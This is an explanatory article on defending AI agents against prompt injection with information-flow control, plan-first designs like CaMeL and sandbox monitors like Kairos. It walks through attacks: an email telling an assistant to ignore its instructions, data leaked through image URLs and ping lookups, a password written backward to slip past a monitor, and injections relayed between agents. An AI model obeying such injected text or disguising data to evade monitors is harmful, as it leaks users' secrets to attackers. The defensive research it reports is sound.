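A sandbox with no connection to the outside would stop an email assistant from leaking anything, but it would also stop it from sending email. The assistant has to read both private messages and messages from strangers, and then send its own. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager. One of the emails, from an outsider, tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to the outsider's address.

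In Lampson's terms, the user is the customer, the assistant is the service, and the outsider takes the owner's place. The outsider's prompt injection can work because the model receives the user's request, the emails and the results of its tools as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark which parts are instructions and which are data, but the marks don't guarantee that the model will treat them differently. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), persistent attackers have repeatedly got past both such marks and filters that search data for hidden instructions. The paper recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security outside it, as Lampson did with programs.

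An ordinary sandbox can't prevent every leak, because it controls what an agent can reach but not what the agent puts in the messages it is allowed to send. The same paper describes two real examples. ChatGPT's Mac app could load images from any web address. Instructions planted in a document got into the app's long-term memory and made it request an invisible image with the user's conversation in the image's address. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running "ping", which tests whether another machine is reachable. To ping a machine by name, a computer first looks the name up on the network. An agent following injected instructions could therefore put a password in the name, and the lookup would carry it to the attacker's server.

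### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and enforces rules about where labeled data may go. Costa and colleagues use a two-part label that lists who may read the data and records whether it came from a trusted source. When an operation combines two items, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result is trusted only if both items were.

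Suppose the mailbox contains a colleague's progress report and the outsider's email. The assistant can't determine which emails contain hidden instructions, so it treats the text of every email as untrusted.

| Step | Who may read the result | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary | Anyone | Yes |
| The assistant reads the progress report | User, manager, colleague | No |
| The assistant reads the outsider's email | Anyone | No |
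| The model combines all of this and proposes an action | User, manager, colleague | No |

Before the assistant acts, ordinary code outside the model checks the proposed action against two rules. The first lets data go only to people who may read it. If the model proposes sending the report to the outsider, the code blocks the action because the outsider may not read the report. The wording of the outsider's email cannot affect this check because the code does not use it.

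The second rule allows important actions only if trusted data alone led to them. Without it, the outsider could still make the assistant send the manager a false report or delete files. But this rule also blocks the email the user asked for, because the model chose to send it after reading untrusted text.

### Planning without reading the mail

The way around this is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. In 2023, Willison proposed using two models. A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools.

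FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies this idea one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The assistant can then produce the summary in three steps:

1. The planning model asks for the emails, and FIDES stores their text in a variable.
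2. The planning model tells the quarantined model to summarize that variable, and FIDES stores the summary in a second variable.
3. The planning model asks to send the contents of the second variable to the manager.

The planning model has read only the user's request and the names of variables, so FIDES treats its choice of action and recipient as trusted. FIDES inserts the summary just before sending and checks that the manager is allowed to read it. The outsider's email can still spoil the summary, for instance by making the quarantined model return an empty one, but it can't add a recipient.

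Some plans depend on what the emails contain. If the user wants a calendar entry for any requested meeting, the planner needs to be told whether there was a request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's output to yes or no and reveal that answer to the planner. This limits the outsider's influence on the planner to one bit, which is harmless if the worst result is an unwanted meeting. It may not be harmless if the bit determines whether the agent makes a payment, as Schroeder de Witt's argument about damaging facts suggests.

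In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before anything reads the emails. An interpreter then runs the program and calls the quarantined model where the program requires it. Because the program is already fixed, an injected instruction can change the contents of the summary but can't add a line to the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on this design, the interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the action.

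The two designs offer different guarantees. CaMeL ensures that untrusted text cannot add actions to the plan, and its policies restrict the data passed to each action. Costa and colleagues proved that label checks like those in FIDES can prevent secrets from flowing directly into anything an attacker can observe, provided the labels are correct. A stricter guarantee, noninterference, requires that secrets have no effect on what the attacker sees. Costa and colleagues did not aim for it because they thought it would essentially forbid an agent to do anything publicly visible after reading a secret.

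### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. In its attack tests, the data that the agent reads during a task includes an attacker's instructions.

Costa and colleagues found that 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent based on GPT-4o and none succeeded once label checks were on. AgentDojo's grader counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers reviewed these by hand and rejected them. They had marked as untrusted exactly the kinds of data in which AgentDojo plants attacks. A real operator has to guess where attacks will appear, so the result shows only that the checks work when the labels are right.

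The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75 | 37 | 59 |
| Travel | 70 | 73 | 41 |
| Banking | 99 | 38 | 53 |
| Slack messages | 93 | 20 | 48 |

These average about 82, 41 and 52 percent when weighted by the number of tasks in each setting. Label checks alone halved the share of tasks the agent completed, and hiding data in variables recovered about a quarter of the loss. With a stronger planning model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41.

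*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. Later reruns confirm the security but not the performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), CaMeL completed 37.5 percent of banking tasks with its policies on, about half its rate with them off. These reruns used different models and software from the original tests, which may explain some of the gap.

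CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because the agent has to plan before seeing the data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without any data policies on industrial maintenance tasks in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 22 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures came from tasks where the need for another step became clear only after the agent had seen some data. Better models can anticipate more of these cases, but they can't complete a task that requires a forbidden data flow.

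The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write plans that covered every situation it could foresee. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with 4 in AgentDojo. The agents retained at most 57 percent of the performance of the strongest unprotected models.

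Newer models also resist the known attacks fairly well. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defense, so on that test CaMeL only made it less useful. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and public. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people who could adapt their attacks succeeded against every leading model. CaMeL's limits on the plan don't depend on whether the model recognizes an attack, so they also apply to attacks nobody has tried yet.

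### Checking everything that leaves the sandbox

FIDES and CaMeL replace the agent's own control software, and they check only the tools they know about. A script that the agent writes and runs can bypass those checks. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the checks around the agent instead. The agent runs unmodified in a virtual machine, and everything it does to the outside must pass through one of three monitored channels, one each for changes to the user's working folder, network traffic, and the conversation with the user. The monitor does not distinguish a script's network request from a tool's.

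Kairos separates confinement, which ensures that no action takes effect until the monitor releases it, from authorization, which decides what to release. The monitor releases an action only if the values that control it, such as an email address, came from a trusted source and the recipient is allowed to see any sensitive data it contains. An address from the user's request counts as trusted, but one that the agent found in an email does not.

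The monitor can hold back a doubtful action and decide on it later. Meanwhile, it shows the agent a temporary copy of the changed file or a stand-in reply and lets the agent keep working. Suppose a web guide tells a programmer's agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Hooks are common, so refusing them all would disrupt ordinary work. The monitor lets the agent continue with the hook in a temporary copy of the folder. When the hook runs and tries to send out a private key, the monitor blocks the transfer. A second language model reviews what happened and discards the hook.

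On AgentDojo, with an agent based on GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47 to 2.7 percent. The agent completed 85 percent of its tasks when nobody attacked, about the same as with no defense, while CaMeL completed 38 percent. When the monitor refused every doubtful action instead of consulting the second model, completion fell to 43 percent with no measurable gain in security. An attacker who could rewrite each injection over six rounds succeeded 8.8 percent of the time against a weaker agent. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so the researchers passed the simulated actions straight to the monitor. The results therefore measure how well Kairos decides what to release, but not whether information can leave its virtual machine in other ways.

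Hempel and colleagues' guarantee of confinement holds only if the monitored channels are the only ones and the monitor and host work correctly. It does not cover covert channels or escapes from the virtual machine. Lampson's argument also needed a complete list of channels.

They also assume that the model provider does not collude with the attacker. An agent has to send its data to the provider's servers for the model to process, so Kairos logs this traffic and lets it through. But an attacker may need only an ordinary account with the provider, as in the Claude Cowork leak. Kairos, as described, would apparently release an upload to an outsider's account unless the operator also checked whose account it was. Running the model inside the sandbox would make this assumption unnecessary, but most users can't run the strongest models themselves.

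Authorization can also fail because the monitor recognizes sensitive data by comparing text, so an agent that wrote a password backward could get it past the check. Hempel and colleagues assume that an injected agent follows the attacker's instructions but doesn't disguise the data. Lampson's malicious service would have disguised it. Against such a program, Kairos still forces every action through the monitor, but the monitor may allow actions that leak sensitive data.

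### What an agent's choices reveal

An agent can leak a secret without putting it in any message. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a medical test result and book a specialist if the result is positive. The booking need not mention the test, but anyone who sees it and knows about the instruction learns the result. Costa and colleagues' guarantee does not cover leaks through an agent's choice of action. To prevent this leak, the system would have to label the booking as secret because it depends on a secret, and then refuse to make it.

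CaMeL is designed to track such dependence, but Garby and colleagues found a gap. The table traces a program with two variables, A and B, that reveals whether a customer's bank balance is above a certain limit.

| Instruction | Balance above the limit | Balance below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Set A and B to "yes" | Both are public | Both are public |
| If the balance is above the limit, set A to "no" | A is "no" and secret | A is still "yes" and public |
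| If A is "yes", set B to "no" | B is still "yes" and public | B is "no" and public |
| If B is "yes", send an email | Email sent | No email |

If the balance is high, the program skips the change to B, so CaMeL never marks B as dependent on the secret. The final check therefore treats the value as public and allows the email to be sent. J. S. Fenton described this kind of leak in the 1970s, soon after Lampson's paper.

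Garby and colleagues found a second leak, which occurs when a policy blocks an action. CaMeL can try again, and whether each attempt succeeds may depend on a secret. Each attempt reveals at most one bit, but a program that keeps trying can extract the whole secret.

Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. A computer-checked proof shows that its programs satisfy a form of noninterference, even when a language model writes them. The proof doesn't rule out leaking information through whether a program finishes, and it assumes that developers have labeled the data correctly.

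Outsiders can influence an agent's choices as well as learn from them. Foerster and colleagues call this influence branch steering. A plan for browsing the web usually includes a step that closes cookie notices, so they built an advertisement that looked like one. The agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. The attack used a step already in the plan and didn't add any.

### Labels that spread and users who approve everything

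Labels become more restrictive as an agent works. Suppose a colleague sent one of ten emails about a project only to the user. A summary of all ten can then go only to those two people, so the system will refuse to send it to the manager. An agent that reads enough documents may end up with a summary that it can't send to anybody. This problem is called label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that better system design reduces the resulting loss of usefulness but can't prevent it, so people also need a way to relax labels.

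Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda that can mark untrusted data as acceptable for a particular purpose. It completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task in which the user told the agent to pay a bill stored in a file and the attacker had replaced the bill. Labels can't distinguish the real bill from the fake one, because both are untrusted text that the user has told the agent to act on. Without the ability to mark untrusted data as acceptable, the agent resisted this attack but couldn't pay genuine bills either. The rewritten attacks that got past Kairos also exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document.

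The system could ask the user each time, but Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests and that attackers can trick them into agreeing. Claude Code's users approved almost every request, and if a user approves everything, the labels only delay a leak. Asking less often should help. In Kairos, when nobody was attacking, the policy allowed 83 percent of the agent's actions by itself and left 17 percent for a person or a second model to judge.

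### Tools and other agents

Under Lampson's transitivity rule, an agent's tools must be either confined or trusted. FIDES has to trust them, because it calculates the label of a tool's result from a description of what the tool may read and write. If a calendar tool secretly copies appointments to another server, the description is wrong, and so are the labels calculated from it. A tool that matches its description can also leak information. A web search reveals its search terms to the search company, so the system has to check the terms as it would check an email.

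Calling another agent creates a less obvious problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applications to a coworker on Slack. One agent read the applications from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email them to an outside address. The coordinating agent copied the summary and the planted instruction in it into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and added the outside email to its plan.

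Every agent had followed its own rules, but untrusted data became a trusted instruction as it passed from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this can happen in almost any hierarchy of two or more such agents if one of their tools returns untrusted data. The agents therefore have to pass on labels as well as text. In the researchers' revised version, each request has separate parts for instructions and data. The instructions may not depend on anything a tool returned. The data keeps its labels and stays hidden from the next agent's planner.

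Attacks on their multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, averaged over five models, and 0.2 percent when each agent used CaMeL separately. None succeeded against the revised version. On the industrial tasks, the revision lowered the task success rate by a further 3 percentage points on average, and by less than 1 point for the two strongest models.

Some widely used agents lack even the basic separation between instructions and data. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular agent that people install on their own computers, and three similar systems, one of which made security a main goal. All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same model's context. OpenClaw users can also install "skills", written instructions that anyone can publish, sometimes with programs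 attached. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills. A user who installs one gives a stranger's instructions, and sometimes code, access to an agent that may already hold the user's passwords and read their email.
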